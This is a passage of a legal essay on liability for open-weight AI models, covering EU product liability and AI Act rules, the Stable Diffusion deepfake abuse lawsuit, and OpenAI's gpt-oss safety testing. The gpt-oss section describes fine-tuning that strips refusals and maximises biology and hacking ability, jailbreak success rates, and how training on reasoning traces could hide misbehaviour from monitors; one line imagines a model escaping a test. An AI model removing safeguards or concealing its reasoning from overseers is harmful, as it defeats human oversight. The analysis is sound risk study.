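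### Proof, damage and disclaimers

A person who sues over an AI model knows far less about it than its developer does. Under Article 9 of the Directive, the court must therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can include documents that the developer has to compile for the purpose. The court can also protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

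Even after disclosure, a defect or its causal link to the damage may be excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. In that case, Article 10 also requires the court to presume the point if the injured person shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut the presumption. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and does not require the injured person to explain how the AI system works. So the patient would not have to find the cause of the wrong answer among billions of weights, but would still need evidence of the answer and of having relied on it.

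A person who downloaded the weights has an unusual advantage here because they have the whole model and can ask it the same question a thousand times to see how often it gives the wrong dose. A chatbot's user depends on the developer's records, and the developer may have changed the model since.

The amount of work disclosure will require is uncertain. The German government estimated that the country's courts would receive about 1,000 requests a year and that each would take a company 40 minutes, for a total cost of €26,000. Forty minutes seems very low for a company that has to find and explain its safety tests for a large AI model, though it may be realistic for a simple product such as a kettle.

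The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the product itself and property used exclusively for work. Article 6 also covers the loss of data not used professionally, so an AI agent that deleted somebody's family photographs could make its developer liable if there was no back-up. The Directive also removes the rule in Germany and Austria that made people bear the first €500 of property damage.

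The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own, so someone fined after relying on a model's tax advice cannot claim under it. It also will not change who bears the losses caused by JPMorgan's AI agent, which the bank leaves to its customers, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Article 15 requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits this liability towards the injured person. A company therefore cannot defend itself against a claim under the Directive with an "as is" clause or the German rule that a donor answers only for gross negligence. The only agreement the Directive specifically allows is between businesses. A manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose software it uses, but the injured person can still sue both.

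### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other recent EU laws also address free software, but they regulate conduct in advance rather than compensate people afterwards. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024), due to apply in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to make digital products secure and to deal with weaknesses that emerge later. Like the Product Liability Directive, it excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

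Under its recitals, commercial activity may include charging a price, requiring personal data, charging more than cost for technical support, or providing a platform through which the supplier makes money from other services. The last example closely resembles releasing open weights to promote a paid cloud service. These recitals do not govern the Product Liability Directive, but a court interpreting the same phrase might well consult them.

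The Act also creates a category between manufacturers and volunteers, called open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks and actively exploited weaknesses. They do not have to meet the full requirements for manufacturers, and authorities cannot fine them for breaching the Act.

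This is the clearest example in EU law of a distinct set of obligations for people who give software away. The obligations match what a steward can do. A foundation cannot control how thousands of companies use its code, but it can give people a way to report a flaw and make sure somebody deals with it. Applied to AI, a similar rule might require a non-profit that publishes weights to receive reports of dangerous answers and post warnings. The present duties concern security, however, so they would not cover an answer that gives the wrong dose of a painkiller.

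### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts open models from the first two duties. According to the text quoted by Interoperable Europe, a model qualifies only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

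The exemption for open models does not apply to a model with systemic risk, roughly one capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the exemption exclude models that the developer monetises, for example by charging for access, requiring users to buy another service, or collecting personal data in return. Developers may still sell optional extras. Licences that allow only research, or that impose extra conditions on companies with many users, also do not qualify, though some proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. The Kimi K3 licence would probably not qualify.

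A company that publishes weights to promote an optional cloud service could therefore keep its exemption under the AI Act and still be strictly liable for defects. The difference is reasonable, because an injured person loses much less when a developer is excused from paperwork than when it is excused from paying compensation. But the two laws work poorly together when a company builds a student's free model into its product. The company bears the liability for the model, while the AI Act exemption means that the student need not supply the technical information that would help the company judge the risk.

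In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act as part of a package to simplify its digital rules, postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The delay concerns the use of AI in sensitive fields, regardless of whether a model's weights are open. It could still affect injured people because, under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Claimants cannot rely on that presumption for duties that do not yet apply.

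### The withdrawn directive and national fault law

When the Commission proposed the new product liability rules in 2022, it also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. That directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

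The European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted new rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service in the EU. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and damaged a European's computer, its developer could argue that neither had happened.

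Since the withdrawal, claims based on fault depend on each country's own law, which Article 2 of the Product Liability Directive leaves intact. National law is the main recourse for companies that suffer a loss and for people whose loss is purely financial. Anyone injured by a model that a student or a non-profit supplied outside a commercial activity must also rely on national law.

The rules differ considerably between countries. Under the French Civil Code, people must pay for damage caused by their fault, with no general distinction between injury and financial loss. In Germany, § 823 of the Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but ordinarily doesn't cover purely financial loss. The injured person must prove that the developer breached a duty of care and was at fault, without the help of the Directive's presumptions.

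Price can therefore still matter in cases the Directive doesn't cover, for instance if a German court treated the student's model as a gift and applied the lower standard for donors.

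## Stable Diffusion: when other people do harm with a released model

Unlike the wrong painkiller dose, which is a model's own error, misuse involves a criminal who comes between the developer and the victim. The best-documented example involves Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. People have used it, often in altered form, to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. The victims did not use the model or accept its licence, so rules about gifts and disclaimers mostly don't affect them. They have difficulty connecting the harm to the company that published the weights.

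### What the developers released

Stability AI, a London company, published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022 with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway. Anybody could download them for free and run the model on a good home computer. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed people to alter the model and use it commercially. It banned a list of uses, including exploiting or harming minors, and anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same bans. The release included a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished picture and blocked sexual ones, but users could switch it off.

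The model was trained on LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned pictures on the web. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the list automatically and warned that it was unvetted and unsuitable for building finished products. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study that found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the list, 1,008 of which outside experts confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) names Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the models trained on the list. LAION withdrew the list and republished it in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). These steps did not change models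 already trained on the original list.

This discovery may matter less to liability than it appears. About one in 1.8 million of the links led to a suspected image. David Thiel, who wrote the study, thought these images probably influenced the model, but he also noted that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. Stability could therefore argue that removing the illegal images would not have prevented the harm. Victims' better complaint is that the developers trained the model on pornography at all. Stability showed there was an alternative in November 2022, when it filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2. Some users called this censorship, and the company loosened the filter in version 2.1 the following month.

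### What people made with it

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, studied one dark-web forum in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law.

The numbers have risen since. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a larger figure for 2025, 8,029, because it includes videos. These figures count what one organisation found, so they reflect its effort as well as the scale of the crime, and they don't show which models offenders used.

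In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) provide better evidence about altered models. They found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer open model, Flux, made to imitate identifiable people. About 96% targeted women, many were advertised for sexual use, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. The study mostly concerned adults, and a download does not prove that somebody made an abusive image, but the study does show that altering these models to imitate identifiable people became common.

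### A suit against Stability AI

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in a federal court in northern California against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July two more plaintiffs joined the suit, and the group added Stability as a defendant. This appears to be the first suit to name an open-weight developer over harm that someone else did with its published model. The plaintiffs' claims are still only allegations, and no court seems to have ruled on whether they have a valid claim against Stability.

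According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the Tennessee plaintiffs allege that a man turned their photographs into abuse images with a phone app that "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, describe apps that other companies built on Stability's open weights. If the case goes further, it will matter whether the app used those weights or sent requests to a model on Stability's own computers, because Stability could monitor such requests. The same three plaintiffs originally sued only xAI, which suggests that victims can struggle to find out which model an app uses.

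The suit includes claims for negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It also includes claims under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people sue over certain sexual crimes committed against them as children, and under a federal law against trafficking. The negligence claim requires the least proof about Stability's state of mind, since the plaintiffs need only show that it should have known of the danger. But American courts are cautious about negligence claims for emotional harm without a bodily injury. Tennessee generally allows them only if the harm is severe and expert evidence supports it.

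CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports an allegation that Stability released the first version knowing that its training data included abuse images. That may be difficult to prove, because the Stanford study came out sixteen months after that release. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about the later versions, alleging that Stability strengthened its safeguards in version 2 and then rolled them back because users found them "prude" and "unpopular". In a statement to NPR, whose report Michigan Public republished, Stability said that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

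The other lawsuits against Stability don't raise the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) describes a claim that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models. If that is true, Stability did the copying itself, and the harm to Getty didn't depend on a criminal misusing the model.

### Would it have happened anyway?

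Courts in the United States and England normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Stability can argue that an offender who could not use its model would have used another. By 2026 several companies had published capable image models, and the two newest plaintiffs say that their abusers used Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot. If the man in Tennessee would have found a similar app built on another company's model, his victims would have been harmed even without Stability's release.

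That argument was weaker in 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and its rival Midjourney ran only on their developers' computers and blocked sexual requests, and the other image models that people could download were much cruder. The plaintiffs can also point to a study, described by Michigan Public, in which researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found version 2 much less popular than the Stability models before and after it. People who disliked the filter could keep using version 1. The obvious substitute for a Stable Diffusion model was therefore often another Stable Diffusion model, and a developer can hardly excuse a careless release by pointing to its own earlier one. But the plaintiffs must then show that the first release was careless too. If it was not, Stability can say that offenders would have used version 1 whatever the company did later.

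A developer might argue that it isn't liable because its competitors were equally careless, so the offender could have done the same harm with a rival model. American law rejects a similar argument when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who carelessly started one is liable, although neither fire was necessary. But both fires reached the house, while a rival model that the offender never opened contributed nothing to the harm. A court would therefore have to extend the rule to help the victim.

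A victim who cannot identify the model also cannot tell which developer to sue. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug could not tell which company had made it, and the California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to their share of the market. New York's highest court refused to do this for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns, unlike doses of the drug, are not interchangeable. Image models also differ from one another, and an app's operator knows which one it installed, so a court would probably expect the victim to get that information first.

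#### Marginal risk

A similar argument has influenced policy debates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. An analyst would identify a threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models make things worse, consider how easily society could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. They found too little research to settle the question for most threats. The proposal was a useful correction, because many warnings at the time ignored what was already possible without open models. It did not clear Stable Diffusion, though, because they did find evidence of added risk in one of their worked examples, intimate images altered without consent.

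The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, pointed out a weakness in the approach. Each release may add only a little risk beyond the last, while the total keeps growing. A developer in 2026 can count the risk from everything published since 2022, including its own models, as existing risk.

Marginal risk and but-for causation can also lead to different results. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would have suffered some harm anyway, and that a release raises the number to 1,300. Three hundred additional victims are a strong reason to take precautions. But for any one of the 1,300, the probability that the release made the difference is only

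(1,300 − 1,000) ÷ 1,300 ≈ 23%

A claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the release had more than doubled the number of victims, so all 1,300 would lose without other evidence. Someone with evidence about a particular offender could still win, for example by showing that he had no technical skill and used an app that needed this model. Otherwise, a developer could do a great deal of harm that no individual victim can trace to it. Regulators do not face this difficulty, because they can act on the total harm.

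### A crime by somebody else

Even if the release was a but-for cause of the harm, Stability can argue that the offender's crime was the real cause. Older cases often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain between a careless act and the harm. But under § 449 of the Second Restatement, if the likelihood of a crime is part of what made someone's conduct negligent, the crime does not excuse them. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after a series of burglaries can still be liable for the next one.

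*Hamilton* is again the developer's most useful precedent. Relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had marketed and distributed the guns carelessly, supplying an illegal market. The court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty. The guns had changed hands many times, the class of possible victims was almost unlimited, and the plaintiffs had not shown that more careful marketing would have kept guns from the killers. A developer that publishes weights is at least as remote from whoever eventually misuses them. In 2005 Congress went further and barred most suits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their products, but AI developers have no comparable immunity.

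Victims can rely on *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). A man bought a young woman's work address from an online investigation company, drove there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the company had to take reasonable care before disclosing information about her, because stalking was a foreseeable result of selling it. The killer's crime did not remove that duty. However, the company dealt with one identifiable customer and could have asked him why he wanted the address, an opportunity Stability did not have with users once the weights were public.

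Victims can argue that this difference counts against the developer, because a developer that knows it will be unable to screen users has more reason to limit what the model can do. According to CyberScoop, the complaint alleges Stability knew that, without safeguards in the model itself, a model capable of explicit images "would foreseeably be used" to make abuse images. The licence's ban on exploiting minors supports that allegation, since it shows that the developers had thought about the danger. The developer's model also produces the harmful picture, whereas the swindlers on Uniswap created their own worthless tokens.

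Foreseeing a crime in general terms does not always create a duty to prevent it. Makers of cameras and photo-editing programs can foresee that some customers will use their products to abuse children, but nobody expects them to stop selling those products. The plaintiffs must show that Stable Diffusion was different, either because it made the crime much easier or because the company could have reduced the danger without losing much of the model's value. Version 2 is helpful evidence on the second point because it still made pictures, even if many users preferred the version that would make sexual ones.

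### When somebody has altered the model

Strict liability under § 402A of the Second Restatement applies only if a product reaches its user "without substantial change". Many abusive images come from models that others have altered, so the developer can argue that the model that caused the harm was not its product.

*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) is a good precedent for this argument. A factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make one job easier, and the machine crushed a seventeen-year-old worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that it did not have to design a machine whose safety features nobody could defeat. Nobel and colleagues write that AI developers could similarly argue that they cannot be responsible for failing to build permanent safeguards into something they designed for other people to modify.

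The same court later made two exceptions that favour victims. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court held that the defence may fail if the manufacturer purposely made the product usable without its safety device. Stable Diffusion's optional filter looks much more like the forklift's guard than the moulding machine's gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery worker lost a hand in a meat grinder after somebody removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of altering its product even when it isn't liable for the design. A warning would do little good here, because an offender who removes a safeguard knows why he is doing it.

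Stability's share of the blame should depend on how the model was altered. Switching off the filter adds nothing to the model, so it could already produce the same images when Stability published it. If someone trains it further on abusive pictures, they may have given it a new ability, and Stability can more plausibly blame them. Some variants fall in between because they make an existing ability more reliable, and experts could argue at length in court over how much each party contributed.

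Tennessee, where the first three plaintiffs live, protects a manufacturer by statute if a later "unforeseeable alteration" made a safe product dangerous. If that law applies, the plaintiffs can argue that alterations of Stable Diffusion were highly foreseeable, since the licence allowed them and the developers encouraged people to build on the model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. The original developer stays liable if its own version was already defective, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. This is a sensible rule for altered models, because the victim can recover from either company and leave them to argue over how to share the cost. It helps less when the person who altered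 the model is anonymous or was not acting commercially.

### The model as a component

The man in Tennessee allegedly used an app, which makes Stability look like the supplier of a component. The question is then much the same as for Google in *Garcia*. Under § 5 of the products volume of the Third Restatement, a commercial supplier is liable only if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

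Courts adopted this rule to protect suppliers of useful materials that other companies misuse. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that made jaw implants from it, and the implants broke down inside patients. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that DuPont was not liable. The court reasoned that Teflon was safe for many purposes, that DuPont had told the company Teflon was not made for medical use, and that the supplier of such a material did not have to investigate every product its customers invented. Some suppliers had already stopped selling materials for implants because they feared lawsuits, and Congress gave suppliers further protection in 1998. An AI developer could say that it too supplies something with thousands of harmless uses, and that it would have to stop releasing models if it were liable for every app built on them.

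The comparison with Teflon fails on how much the finished product adds to the component. A jaw implant needed a designer who understood jaws, but an app that undresses people in photographs may add little to an image model besides a simple screen and a way to pay. The model itself generates the abusive picture, so victims can argue that the component was defective without having to prove that Stability helped with the app. They would still have to persuade a court that a model is defective when it does what its user asks. The usual American test for a defective design helps them because it depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and victims can point to version 2 as that alternative.

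Reports of the complaint do not mention Stability helping to build the Tennessee app, so a claim based on participation seems unlikely to succeed. Such a claim would be stronger if a developer gave an app's creators technical support or trained a version of the model for them.

### Does giving up control reduce the risk of liability?

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues conclude that "the most irreversible form of openness" may carry the least legal risk. A developer that publishes powerful weights without safeguards can rely on an "as is" licence and on the rule against recovering purely financial losses. It can also argue that it was not a proximate cause of what strangers did later and could not have stopped them. As the weights spread, victims struggle to trace the harm to anyone in particular. A developer that publishes its safety tests and records of its model's behaviour,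 however, gives claimants evidence to use against it. The law may therefore reward the more dangerous kind of openness and discourage the kind that helps outsiders check a model.

The suit against xAI and Stability allows an unusual comparison between a company that ran its model and one that published the weights. One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single photograph of her. US law requires online services to report suspected abuse, but xAI allegedly sent only one tip about the plaintiff, left out the generated images and didn't give investigators the internet address that would have identified the stepfather. Nobody can make equivalent accusations against the developer of downloaded weights, because it doesn't see what people ask the model for. Publishing the weights therefore removes these possible failures, along with the evidence of them.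 Nobel and colleagues also seem right about transparency. The Stanford researchers could examine Stable Diffusion's training data only because LAION had published it, and the plaintiffs now rely on what the researchers found.

Yet several of the defences are weak in this case, because the plaintiffs never agreed to a licence and their loss is not financial. That leaves the arguments about causation and control. Lack of control is a weak defence if the court looks at the decision to publish, because Stability could predict at that point that some people would misuse the model and that it would be unable to intervene.

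Foreseeability therefore weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Nobel and colleagues wrote that irreversible openness "may" carry the least risk, and they were describing arguments developers could make, not a rule courts had adopted. Even a developer with a weak defence benefits if victims cannot find out which model an offender used or prove that he would not have used another. Under present law, publishing weights probably does reduce a developer's chance of being successfully sued for misuse, though mostly because victims have difficulty proving their case, not because the developer owes less care.

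They propose targeting particular parts of an AI system. They suggest penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components, perhaps by limiting the defences available when people suffer physical or emotional harm. They would also protect developers who publish information that makes a model easier to audit, and they want the law to recognise arrangements between fully open and fully closed, such as letting auditors inspect a dataset that the public cannot download. They worry that broader liability could end small projects that cannot afford a lawsuit. This is a serious concern for a student, but it is not a convincing reason to excuse a company that trains a model on billions of pictures.

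### Fine-tuners, apps and hosts

People other than the original developer can also be defendants, and they often know more about the danger. Someone who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose, usually knows the purpose. If that person advertises a variant for making abusive images, the harm is foreseeable. Criminal law increasingly covers this conduct. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed on rules that make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, an agreement that IWF (2026) welcomed. Civil claims are less promising, because many fine-tuners are anonymous and have little money.

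The EU's AI Act would not normally impose a developer's duties on someone who teaches an image model to imitate one person. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Teaching a model to imitate one person takes a tiny fraction of that.

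Companies that run apps have more control than fine-tuners because they can refuse requests, check uploaded photographs and close accounts. They also earn money from each user. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that Minnesota banned apps and websites that create sexual images of people without their consent from August 2026, with fines of $500,000 per violation, and that xAI failed to have the law blocked. A teenager has sued the operator of one such app, ClothOff. But Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* notes that prosecutors struggle when the people behind these services live abroad or hide behind other platforms. A private claimant has fewer resources than a prosecutor. These obstacles give victims a practical reason to pursue the company that made the underlying model, though they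 do not prove that the company was careless.

Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, are easier to find. They did not create the weights, but they can read the descriptions people upload with them, require users to log in and remove models that are plainly meant for abuse. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold a host liable when misuse was foreseeable and the host could have prevented it, but they warn that this might discourage companies from providing an essential service. Choi proposes similar duties for sites that host donated code. Nobel and colleagues also cite a 2024 LinkedIn post accusing Hugging Face of refusing to remove projects built on datasets known to contain abuse images, though a single post is weak evidence of how the site behaves.

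Hosts can make harmful models harder to find. Most of the variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, after pressure from the companies that processed its payments, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. The ban made new copies harder to find but did not delete those people had already downloaded. Removing a popular base model achieves less. The Stanford study recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, and Runway took version 1.5 off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users uploaded their own copies.

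American hosts may also have a defence that developers lack. Section 230, the law that Snap relied on, could protect a host if a model uploaded by a user counts as other people's content. A developer that uploads its own weights cannot say that somebody else provided them. The protection has limits, including an exception for federal criminal law, and courts have not settled how it applies to model weights. If it does protect hosts, victims will have to pursue the developer, which can no longer remove the model, while the host, which can, will face little pressure to do so.

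Nobel and colleagues also propose a "duty to inquire" for businesses that use open models. Before installing a model, a business would have to read its documentation and any reports of known weaknesses, and the duty would grow with the risk of the planned use. This would suit a hospital choosing a free model to answer patients' questions about medicines, but it would not affect somebody who wants a model because it is dangerous. It also depends on the developer publishing useful information, since a business can hardly check training data for abuse images if it is not allowed to see the data.

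## gpt-oss: what reasonable care requires before an irreversible release

A developer that publishes a model's weights must take most of its precautions before release. If the model later harms someone, a negligence claim will depend heavily on what the developer tested, found and changed beforehand. OpenAI left an unusually detailed record of these steps in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss under a standard open-source licence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the patient in the painkiller example could have run it at home.

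### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI trained both models to refuse dangerous requests and checked how often they did. But, as OpenAI acknowledged, people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so tests of the published version are weak evidence of what a hostile user could do with it.

The company therefore made two altered versions of the larger model and released neither. It tried to make one as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The study assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

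OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered versions would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be much more dangerous than the open models people could already download.

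The altered biology model did well on written questions but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test of this skill, scientists supplied 52 procedures that were not available online and wrote three questions about each. No model reached OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. The altered model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High level, on only one of four internal biology tests, by a single point.

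The hacking version improved little. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. The exception was the test on unpublished procedures, where even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than all three. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added slightly to what open models could do in biology. They did not alter the Chinese models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated gpt-oss's lead.

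Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, which made the extra risk from gpt-oss look smaller. A developer could take advantage of this by waiting for a rival to publish first. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk their own release adds.

OpenAI's researchers also list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. They had little specialist training data, used simple tools, and tested mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The results are still good evidence that OpenAI took care over biology and hacking in August 2025, because it looked for the danger that an open release creates and tried hard to produce it.

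### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked three outsiders to review its method: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They read an early draft, received unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created the test that uses unpublished procedures.

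OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted it to use a stronger method of drawing out the model's abilities in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- They wanted it to stop using one test of laboratory procedures in its risk thresholds, because the test reflected the real danger imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
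- They wanted it to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused the questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

These are reasonable replies, although in the third OpenAI concedes that the tests did not resemble openly malicious requests. OpenAI did not explain why it rejected the other eight recommendations. Because this is the company's own summary, a claimant's lawyers would want to see the reviewers' original comments.

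SecureBio also tested the altered biology model and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and less thorough than o3.

A jury might also ask how independent the reviewers were. Ramakrishnan points out that several METR employees used to work for leading AI companies, and that organisations like METR depend on those companies for access to models. These ties don't mean METR's advice was poor, but a review that a developer can decline, or end after an hour of questions, is weaker evidence of care than an inspection the developer must accept.

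### Ordinary mistakes

OpenAI investigated deliberate misuse more thoroughly than the kind of mistake that injured the patient in the painkiller example. It did run HealthBench, a test that uses realistic health conversations, and the larger model scored 57.6% and the smaller one 42.5%. But these overall scores do not show how often either model recommends a dangerous dose.

In a separate test of short factual questions, without web access, the larger model answered wrongly 78% of the time and the smaller one 91%. The questions must have been hard, because o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, was wrong 75% of the time. The gpt-oss models may do much better on a question about a common painkiller, but OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that they sometimes state falsehoods. Under the American rule on dangerous gifts, that knowledge supports a duty to warn. OpenAI did warn that the models do not replace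 a medical professional and are not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

It also disclosed that users can sometimes make the models break a business's instructions. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss, for example, might instruct it never to recommend a dose. When users tried to make the models break this kind of instruction, the larger model still followed it 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. A pharmacy that relied on such an instruction alone after OpenAI published these figures would have trouble blaming OpenAI for the result.

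### Precautions that survive release

Testing prevents harm only if the developer acts on a bad result. If an altered version of the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer could keep the model private or offer it only as a hosted service. It could also try to build a model that stays safe after others alter it, but Ramakrishnan reports that research on such safeguards has not yet succeeded and may never.

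One possible precaution is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI filtered out some harmful text before training gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology, but it did about as well.

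O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering the training data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. The OpenAI result does not refute them, because halving the text on a subject, unlike removing it all, may leave enough for a model to learn the facts. But Wallace and colleagues think an attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous by training it on the documents OpenAI had left out, so even thorough filtering may only make an attack slower and more expensive.

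Filtering also has to happen early. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on specialised chips, and a developer that discovered a problem at the end might have to repeat much of that work. A court that looked only at the weeks before release could conclude that filtering was too expensive, even though it would have been affordable a year earlier. Filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than error, because removing text about medicines would not teach a model the right dose of a painkiller.

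Another lasting precaution is to make a model easier for other people to supervise. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies that use them can monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI did not train the models to keep objectionable content out of this reasoning, because earlier research suggested that such training could teach them to misbehave without showing it there. The drawback is that the reasoning can include false or offensive statements, so OpenAI told companies to filter it before showing it to users.

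### A worked example of the Hand formula

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a developer could spend $2 million on extra testing and filtering, which would reduce the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.6%. The expected harm would fall by

(1% − 0.6%) × $1 billion = $4 million

The precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, so reasonable care requires it.

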